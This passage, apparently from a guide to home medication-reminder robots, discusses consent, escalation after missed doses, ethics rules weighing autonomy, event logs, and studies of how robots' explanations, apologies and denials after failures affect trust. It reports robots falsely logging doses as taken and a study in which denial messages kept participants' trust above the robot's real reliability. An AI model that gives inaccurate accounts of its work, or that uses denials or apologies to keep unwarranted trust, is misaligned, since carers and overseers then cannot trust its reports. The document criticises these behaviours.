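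The robot can then summarise: "I will remind you at 8 in the morning and 8 at night. I can tell when the box opens, but not whether you swallow a tablet. My silence doesn't always mean that nothing is due, because I may be switched off."

Families may need to repeat this session. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* points out that a robot's software may improve, or its parts wear out, while the user still thinks of the robot as it was on the first day. People can also become more confident in the robot after months without an obvious failure, even if it has not improved.

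The daily reminder should be much shorter. "It's 8 o'clock. Your list shows one apixaban tablet now" is enough, and reciting the error rate twice a day would teach her to stop listening. If she doesn't respond, the robot can add more help, such as naming the compartment. The robot in *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task* (Wilson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) was also designed to give people only as much help as they needed, so that they kept control of their medicines. This principle comes from occupational therapy.

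### Confirming, undoing or leaving it to the system

You and Zhou tested how much control people want over what a medication system records. Their system, which wasn't a robot, recognised a medicine container and logged a dose in one of three ways. It saved the entry only after the user confirmed it, saved it without confirmation but offered an undo button, or did everything automatically with neither option. Participants tried each version with empty containers or dummy medicine in three situations: a dose on time, a late or missed dose, and the wrong medicine.

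The table shows how the 32 people who tried all three versions ranked and rated them. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and those for control and trust come from the 27 people who answered every item.

| | Confirm first | Log, then undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Trust | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
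| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

People liked the fully automatic version least, even though it interrupted them least. The difference between confirming and undoing was too small to show which one people prefer.

Full automation was more popular in the interviews, where five of 11 older adults preferred it. Several of the five had poor memory or found small screens and buttons difficult, so each request to confirm was another task to remember or another button to press. Others were busy and wanted the system to handle routine doses. Three interviewees preferred to confirm first, mainly because of privacy and control, and the other three preferred the undo button because they wanted to check the system's work. Only three of the 32 had ranked full automation first, so at least two of the five either weren't among the 32 or gave a different answer in the interview.

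Even people who preferred full automation didn't want it for everything. One still wanted to confirm prescription changes and data sharing, another wanted a check when the system suspected the wrong medicine, and a third wanted the final say over dose changes. You and Zhou recommend automating routine steps, letting users undo log entries, and asking for explicit confirmation before changing a prescription or sharing records.

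The study can't show which version people trusted appropriately, because all three used the same recognition process and its accuracy never varied. The ratings measure only perceived trust. A test of calibration would have the system log the wrong medicine in, say, one trial in ten and count how many of those errors people caught with each version.

Testing might expose weaknesses in both confirmation and undo. A user can be wrong when she confirms an entry, as with any other acknowledgement. Undo works only if she notices the wrong entry, and she might also undo a correct one because she has forgotten taking the tablet. The robot should therefore show a correction beside the original entry instead of replacing it: "8:04, compartment emptied. 9:30, she said she had not taken it. Not known."

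### When the robot and the patient disagree

Suppose the robot announces at 8 pm that an apixaban tablet is due, and the patient says she has already taken it. The robot doesn't know who is right, so it has no reason either to insist or to apologise. It could reply:

"You may be right. My list shows one apixaban tablet at 8 pm. Your daughter entered that on 3 March, and nobody has changed it since. The evening compartment hasn't opened today, but you could have taken a tablet from somewhere else. Let's check before you decide. You could look at the pharmacy label, or I can call your daughter or the pharmacist."

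The screen should show the same information, with the date of the last edit in large type. If she says that her doctor changed the prescription last week, the robot could answer, "Then my list may be out of date. I'll ask your daughter to check it with the pharmacist. I'll stop reminding you to take this tablet until someone has checked."

The robot never tells her to take or skip the tablet. It also separates what it detected (a closed compartment) from what someone typed in (the schedule), since either could be wrong. The date of the schedule entry matters because an entry from March can't reflect a prescription that changed in June.

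The robot should refer the person to a pharmacist as well as show its source, because Wang and colleagues found that most people followed the time the robot gave whether or not it explained its record. The pharmacist may have gone home by 8 pm, so the robot also needs an out-of-hours number. Until someone confirms whether she took the dose, the record should read "Not known. She says she took it. Evening compartment closed. Daughter called at 8:06."

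### Hearing loss and dementia

A patient with hearing loss may say yes to a question she didn't fully hear. The robot should display its words as it speaks them and ask a question she can't answer with "yes," such as "Which tablet are you taking now?" The occupational therapists who advised Wilson and colleagues suggested that a robot could point at a misplaced pill to help someone who doesn't see or hear well. A mobile robot could also stop beside the pillbox.

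The robot should express doubt in its words and on its screen, because a patient may miss it in the robot's tone of voice. The robot in *Sense and Sensibility* spoke 10% more slowly and paused more when it was acting uncertain. A robot that slows down to help someone hear could therefore sound unsure of a correct reminder.

An honest statement at the wrong moment can be dangerous for a patient with dementia. "I don't know whether you took your tablet" is useful to her daughter, but the patient might take another one. The robot should send that sentence to the carer and tell the patient only what happens next, such as "Your daughter is going to check your tablets." Asking "Did you take it?" has a similar problem, because it tests the memory she has lost. "Let's look in the box together" is better if she can follow it and each compartment of the box has been set up to hold one dose.

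The error rates, the setup demonstration and the disagreement script are meant for a patient who can remember a limit and weigh evidence. If the patient can't, the carer needs this information, and the robot should call the carer at the first sign of disagreement. The patient still deserves a plain explanation of what the robot is and who sees its records, repeated as often as needed.

These phrases are suggestions, and a household or manufacturer should test them with the people who will hear them, because other volunteers' reactions can mislead. In *Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot*, Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz (2019) describe their medication-sorting robot, which university students rated very well but most of the people with Parkinson's disease who tried it rated poorly. The people with Parkinson's had their own routines at home and needs that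 the students didn't share.

### Consent to sharing records

A record detailed enough not to mislead also reveals more about the patient's day, such as when she gets up and how often she refuses a tablet. Some of You and Zhou's interviewees valued having their family monitor the record, while one wanted a physical switch to take the system offline. The patient should therefore decide who sees her record, and sharing should be off until she agrees to it.

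A single "I agree" at setup covers too many recipients and uses. The household can ask the patient about each recipient separately: whether her daughter may receive alerts about doses marked "missed" or "not known", whether her daughter may also read the full log, whether the pharmacist may have a monthly summary, and whether the manufacturer may use the data to count errors. For each, the patient should know what the recipient will see, how long they can keep it and how to stop the sharing. Sound and video need their own question, because recordings may include visitors who haven't agreed to be recorded.

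Relatives and professionals may disagree about when a robot should record someone. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes research in which carers and medical staff considered a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. When the person asked it to stop, the medical staff put dignity and autonomy first, while the carers saw the filming as part of their duty. The designers responded with software that analyses the position of the person's joints and doesn't store the images. A medication robot could similarly save "compartment empty at 8:10" and delete the photograph.

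A person with dementia may still be able to make this decision. She may understand "Can your daughter see when you take your tablets?" on a good morning even if she can't follow a privacy policy. It is best to ask early, write down her answer and ask again as her condition or the robot's functions change. If she can no longer decide, who may decide for her depends on the country's law, and being her daughter may not be enough.

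She can also stop sharing later. The daughter's app should then show "Sharing is off" instead of an empty list, which the daughter may take to mean that no doses were missed.

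## Responding to missed doses and robot errors

At 8:30 am, half an hour after the apixaban patient's morning tablet was due, the robot has no evidence that she took it. Nobody can tell yet whether she missed the dose or the robot failed to detect it, so the response has to be safe in either case.

### The order of response

The times below are examples for her 8 am dose, which she can still take until 2 pm. Her pharmacist would have to check them.

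| Time | Step | Go on to the next step if |
|---|---|---|
| 8:15 and 8:30 | The robot repeats the prompt | The dose is still unconfirmed |
| 8:45 | The robot looks for other evidence | The tablet is still in the box, or the evidence is missing or contradictory |
| 9:00 | The robot alerts her daughter, then a neighbour if the daughter hasn't replied by 9:30 | Nobody can establish what happened, or they don't know what to do about it |
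| Well before 2 pm | The daughter calls the pharmacist or prescriber | (Last step) |

Repeating "Take your heart tablet" is dangerous if the user has already taken it and the sensor missed it. "Let's look in the morning compartment" is safer because an empty compartment may stop her from taking a second tablet. If the robot already has a sign that she removed the tablet, it should skip this prompt. Two repeats are enough, since more may only teach her to say yes.

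The other evidence should come from a different source. For example, if the lid switch hasn't registered an opening, a mobile robot can drive to the pillbox and photograph the compartment. If the robot can't find her or she doesn't respond, she may have fallen, so it should alert her daughter immediately.

*Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes ElliQ, a home robot, as able to keep track of medicines and notify a carer if its user feels unwell. A medication alert should include the robot's evidence. If a daughter caring for her mother reads "Not known. Morning compartment full at 8:45, no answer to three prompts", she can phone and ask her mother to look in the box. If she instead reads "Not known. Compartment empty, but she says she hasn't taken it", she should make sure her mother doesn't take another tablet until they know more.

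The pharmacist's advice also depends on that evidence, because a dose that was missed and one that may have been taken need different responses. The daughter should have the medicine, the dose, the time it was due and the contents of the box ready when she calls. Signs of a stroke or serious bleeding need an ambulance at once, at any step.

### How the medicine, the time and a refusal change the response

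With a medicine such as amiodarone, which keeps working when a dose is late, an alert about one late tablet can usually wait for the carer's next visit. A double dose of a sulfonylurea can be dangerous, so the robot should stop prompting and call someone as soon as it has conflicting evidence about whether the person took the tablet.

The household can set the latest time for an alert by working backwards from the last time the patient can take the dose. If the daughter needs 90 minutes to leave work and reach her mother, an alert after 12:30 pm comes too late for the 2 pm limit. An alert at 8:10 am would leave plenty of time, but if her mother usually takes the tablet at 8:20, the daughter would get needless alerts most mornings and might start ignoring them.

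A refusal needs a different response from silence. The patient has heard the prompt and answered it, so repeating it every five minutes is nagging. The robot can record "refused", ask once whether the tablet is causing a problem, and offer to call the pharmacist. It is harder to decide whether the robot should tell someone about the refusal when the patient doesn't want it to.

### A robot that weighed benefit, harm and autonomy

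Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a robot to make that decision. They described it in *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 article in Scientific American. The robot was a Nao, the small humanoid that also gave the supplement advice in Giorgi and colleagues' experiment. It could walk to patients, bring them medicine, talk with them and email an overseer, typically a doctor.

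The overseer entered the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop. They also entered the most good the medicine could do and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot used these to calculate how far each possible action satisfied or violated three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The scores ran from −2 (a severe violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) and changed over time.

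*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* describes an imaginary patient, Edith, who is late taking her medicine. When she is an hour late and the medicine can safely wait, a reminder scores (0, 0, −1) for harm, good and autonomy, while no reminder scores (0, 0, 2), so the robot does not remind her. As the delay becomes a threat to her health, a reminder scores (1, 1, −1) and then (2, 2, −1), and the robot reminds her.

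If the patient refuses, the robot must either accept the refusal or notify the overseer. A machine-learning program derived a rule for this choice from four cases on which medical ethicists agreed. Under the rule, the robot challenges the patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to do good.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) work through one of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make her only a little more comfortable.

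| | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

If the robot notifies no one, she suffers no harm (0) and loses a small benefit (−1). Neither value is enough to trigger the rule, so the robot accepts her refusal.

Suppose the medicine also prevents some harm, so that notifying scores (1, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (−1, −1, 2). Accepting the refusal would now fail to prevent harm, so the robot sends the email. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* explains the robot by adding up the scores, but here both options would total zero. The Andersons' rule doesn't work by addition, and Anderson and Anderson (2014) say in *GenEth* that they had earlier proved that fixed weights for each duty can't capture how the duties interact.

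### Who sets the values?

Hooker and Kim object that the scores, such as two points for autonomy and one for comfort, rest on ethicists' intuitions rather than on anything in the case itself. They argue that irrelevant details can sway intuitions, and that experts' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their evidence for the second claim is indirect because, as they acknowledge, it concerns whether ethicists behave as they say people should.

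The Andersons' scores depend a great deal on the designer's judgment. A footnote to Anderson and Anderson (2015), *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent*, explains that they never scored autonomy at −2 when a health worker tried again to persuade a patient, because nobody would force the patient to take the treatment. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, takes one point off autonomy when a later Nao robot warns a patient and two when it notifies someone. Both scoring choices are reasonable, but no measurement could show that either is correct.

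The Andersons' best reply is that ethicists largely agree with their system. In *GenEth*, five ethicists answered 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. But one of the five worked on the project and gave the system's answer every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112 (85%). The system had also learned from 60% of the cases in the questions. Agreement doesn't show that the ethicists are right, or that patients would choose the same values.

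The Andersons think machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim point out that not choosing is itself a choice. If a reminder robot doesn't decide whether to report a missed dose, then in practice no one is notified.

Asking the patient in advance avoids much of the difficulty of deciding when the robot should report a refused dose. Hooker and Kim argue that interfering with someone's decision doesn't violate their autonomy if they have given informed consent to the interference. The household could ask the patient at setup, "If you refuse your heart tablet, may the robot tell your daughter, and how long should it wait?" Experts would still have to estimate the harm of a missed dose, but they can check their estimates against medical evidence.

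The Andersons assumed a competent adult patient, so their rule doesn't settle what to do when dementia may be causing a refusal. The rule also depends on an accurate record of what the patient did. If a lid switch fails, a robot with a perfect ethical rule could still email the doctor to report a missed dose when the patient has already taken the tablet.

### When the robot was wrong

Suppose the daughter visits on Thursday and finds Tuesday morning's apixaban still in its compartment, although the robot logged the dose as "Taken. Compartment empty at 8:10." She should first find out which doses her mother has missed and ask the pharmacist what to do about them. Her mother shouldn't take Tuesday's tablet to catch up.

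Next, she corrects Tuesday's record by adding a note beside the original entry: "Missed. Daughter found the tablet on Thursday at 10:00." Other entries that relied on the same sensor since someone last confirmed it worked may also falsely report success. She should change these to "not known" unless she can settle them by looking in the box.

When a robot wrongly records a dose as taken, the patient and everyone who uses the record need to know. A patient's daughter could tell her, "The robot thought you'd taken Tuesday's tablet, but it was still in the box. I'll ring you about your tablets until we've fixed it." The nurse and pharmacist need the dates of any entries that may be wrong, because a doctor who believed the log might have blamed the drug for a problem caused by missed doses.

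After an error, someone has to find the step that failed. The sensor may have stuck, the software may have misread it, or the robot may have checked the wrong day's compartment. Replacing the sensor fixes only the first problem. If the fault came with a software update, the manufacturer should warn other households that have the same version.

Until the household knows the cause, it needs another way to manage the medicine, such as a phone call at 8 am and 8 pm with a paper chart beside the pillbox. The daughter should switch off the robot's medication prompts so that her mother doesn't get two sets of reminders, and tell her that she can no longer conclude anything about her tablets from the robot's silence. The robot can keep prompting her to exercise if the fault doesn't affect those prompts.

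Before medication reminders resume, the household should recreate the failure. The daughter can put a mint in a compartment, close it and check that the robot detects it, doing this 60 times across different compartments. If the robot is right every time and the tests are independent, its error rate at this task is probably below about 5%. She should then repeat the tests with real doses and keep the phone calls going until those tests are complete.

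### What the event log must hold

The carer's record is too brief to explain a failure like this. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) propose in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Their "ethical black box" stores time-stamped sensor readings, motor commands, the resulting movements, and the robot's decisions, ideally with reasons.

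Data flow only from the robot to the box, so recording can't change what the robot does. The one-way flow could also prevent a robot from reusing its own false reports as memories, as happened in Shaji and colleagues' experiment. Winfield and colleagues suggest that a robot could use the box to answer "Why did you just do that?", but acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule.

The draft standard makes most of the useful information optional. The table compares the standard with what an investigator would need after a missed or wrongly recorded dose.

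| What the investigator needs to know | What the log should hold | Status in the 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| When each event happened | The robot's clock and the box's own clock | Required |
| Whether the robot was working | Battery level and Wi-Fi status | Optional |
| What the robot detected | Sensor readings, sound and images | Optional |
| What the robot said | The text of each reply | Optional |
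| Why it wrote "taken" | The decision and the reason | Optional |
| Which software it was running | The robot's version number | Optional |
| Which schedule it followed | Medicine, dose, times and last edit | No standard field |
| Whether the alert arrived | Times sent, delivered and opened | No standard field |
| Whom to contact | The person responsible for the robot | Required |

A manufacturer can add its own fields for the schedule and alerts, but a robot could meet the draft's requirements without recording anything that explains a false success report. So even if the manufacturer says the robot has a black box, a buyer should ask which fields the log contains.

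*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box should record the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning. For the Andersons' robot, that would mean saving the duty scores behind each decision to notify or stay silent. An investigator could then tell whether the doctor had entered the wrong harm value or the robot had misapplied the rule.

When the box is full, it overwrites the oldest records first, so the daughter should ask for a copy as soon as she finds an error. Each record also has a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents that can reveal accidental damage. The draft doesn't call for a cryptographic checksum, so someone who deliberately changed a record could calculate a matching code. If the log stores sound or images, the patient needs to agree to that separately.

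A log alone may not explain what happened. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, imagine a grandmother whose home robot reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot wanders about. It has not called anyone, and her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why.

Winfield and colleagues say investigators should ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. They recommend keeping this work separate from assigning blame, as aviation does, so that people feel able to report mistakes. A daughter who fears being blamed for trusting the log may not mention that she had stopped checking the pillbox, and investigators could then miss that the household had lost its only outside check.

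Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) rehearsed this process with volunteers in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Some volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robot, and others interviewed them and compared their accounts with the black box data. A care provider could rehearse a missed dose in the same way to find out whether its log contains the information investigators would need, before a real patient is harmed.

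### Explanations, apologies and denials

What a robot says after a failure can change how people use it, even if its failure rate stays the same. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 16 of the 19 people they recruited online. Each completed 60 trials in a simulated hospital, choosing whether to let a robot deliver medicines by itself or steer it. The robot succeeded on 75% of the deliveries it made by itself.

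After each failure, participants saw one of four kinds of message. A short explanation might mention a power problem. A long one might add that a smudge had interfered with the cameras and a staff member had cleaned the lens. The apology included the promise "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." The denial blamed something else, such as wrong room information.

The researchers used participants' choices to estimate whether each person's trust was high or low at each point, and how likely it was to change.

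| After the delivery | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Success | 100% | 21% |

Denial was best at preserving high trust, and a long explanation was the best message for restoring low trust. A single successful delivery restored low trust about twice as often as the long explanation did. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but see no problem with denial when it is truthful.

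These estimates are rough, and the researchers give no margins of error. Even if all 16 people had sent the robot every time, only about 240 deliveries would have failed, or 60 per message if the messages were equally common. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any message worked better than saying nothing.

High trust was a mistake under this experiment's scoring. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully, lost 100 when it failed and earned 30 for steering it themselves. At the robot's 75% success rate, letting it deliver earned an average of only 12.5 points (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100). The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match manual steering. Yet people with high trust let it make all the simple deliveries and 91% of the complex ones. Denial preserved their trust best, so it also did the most to keep them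 choosing the lower-scoring option.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues tested robot apologies in person in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (December 2025). Thirty university students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. The robot succeeded once and failed once in each task. After each failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

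In the fetching task, average trust fell from 76.5 out of 100 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology. The increase made up 44% of the loss, compared with 38% in the counting task. Much of the recovery came from participants finding the robot friendly and communicative, while ratings of its competence recovered less. Every group received an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened without one.

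After one failure, 90% of the students would have given the robot another similar task, but only 63% would after two. These students stated their preferences about a task with bricks, while Mangalindan and colleagues inferred trust from repeated choices, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. The fall to 63% isn't necessarily a problem to fix, because two failures in two simple tasks are good evidence that a robot is unreliable. Several students gave that as their reason.

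Naderi and colleagues suggest that after two errors a robot should switch to showing its evidence, asking a person to confirm, or using a safer fallback. With an anticoagulant, one false report of success should trigger the fallback.

An apology can worsen calibration because it raises trust without changing how often the robot is right. In an invented example, 85% of a robot's "taken" entries are correct, but the patient's daughter believes 97% are. After she finds a tablet still in the box that the robot had logged as taken, her estimate falls to 87%. The robot apologises and promises to do better, and her estimate rises to 93%. Her error has grown from 2 percentage points to 8, and she may again skip the checks that would catch the next false entry.

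If the failure had lowered her estimate to 60%, the same apology might have brought it closer to 85%. But she can't tell from the apology which case she is in. Finding an error may be a family's best chance to correct its overtrust.

The robot can still be polite and honest by saying, "I'm sorry. I recorded Tuesday's tablet as taken when it was still in the box." It can honestly add "It won't happen again" only if someone has fixed the fault and tested the repair. After the 60 tests with mints, the daughter could tell the nurse, "We replaced the sensor, and it was right all 60 times, but it still can't detect whether Mum swallows the tablet."
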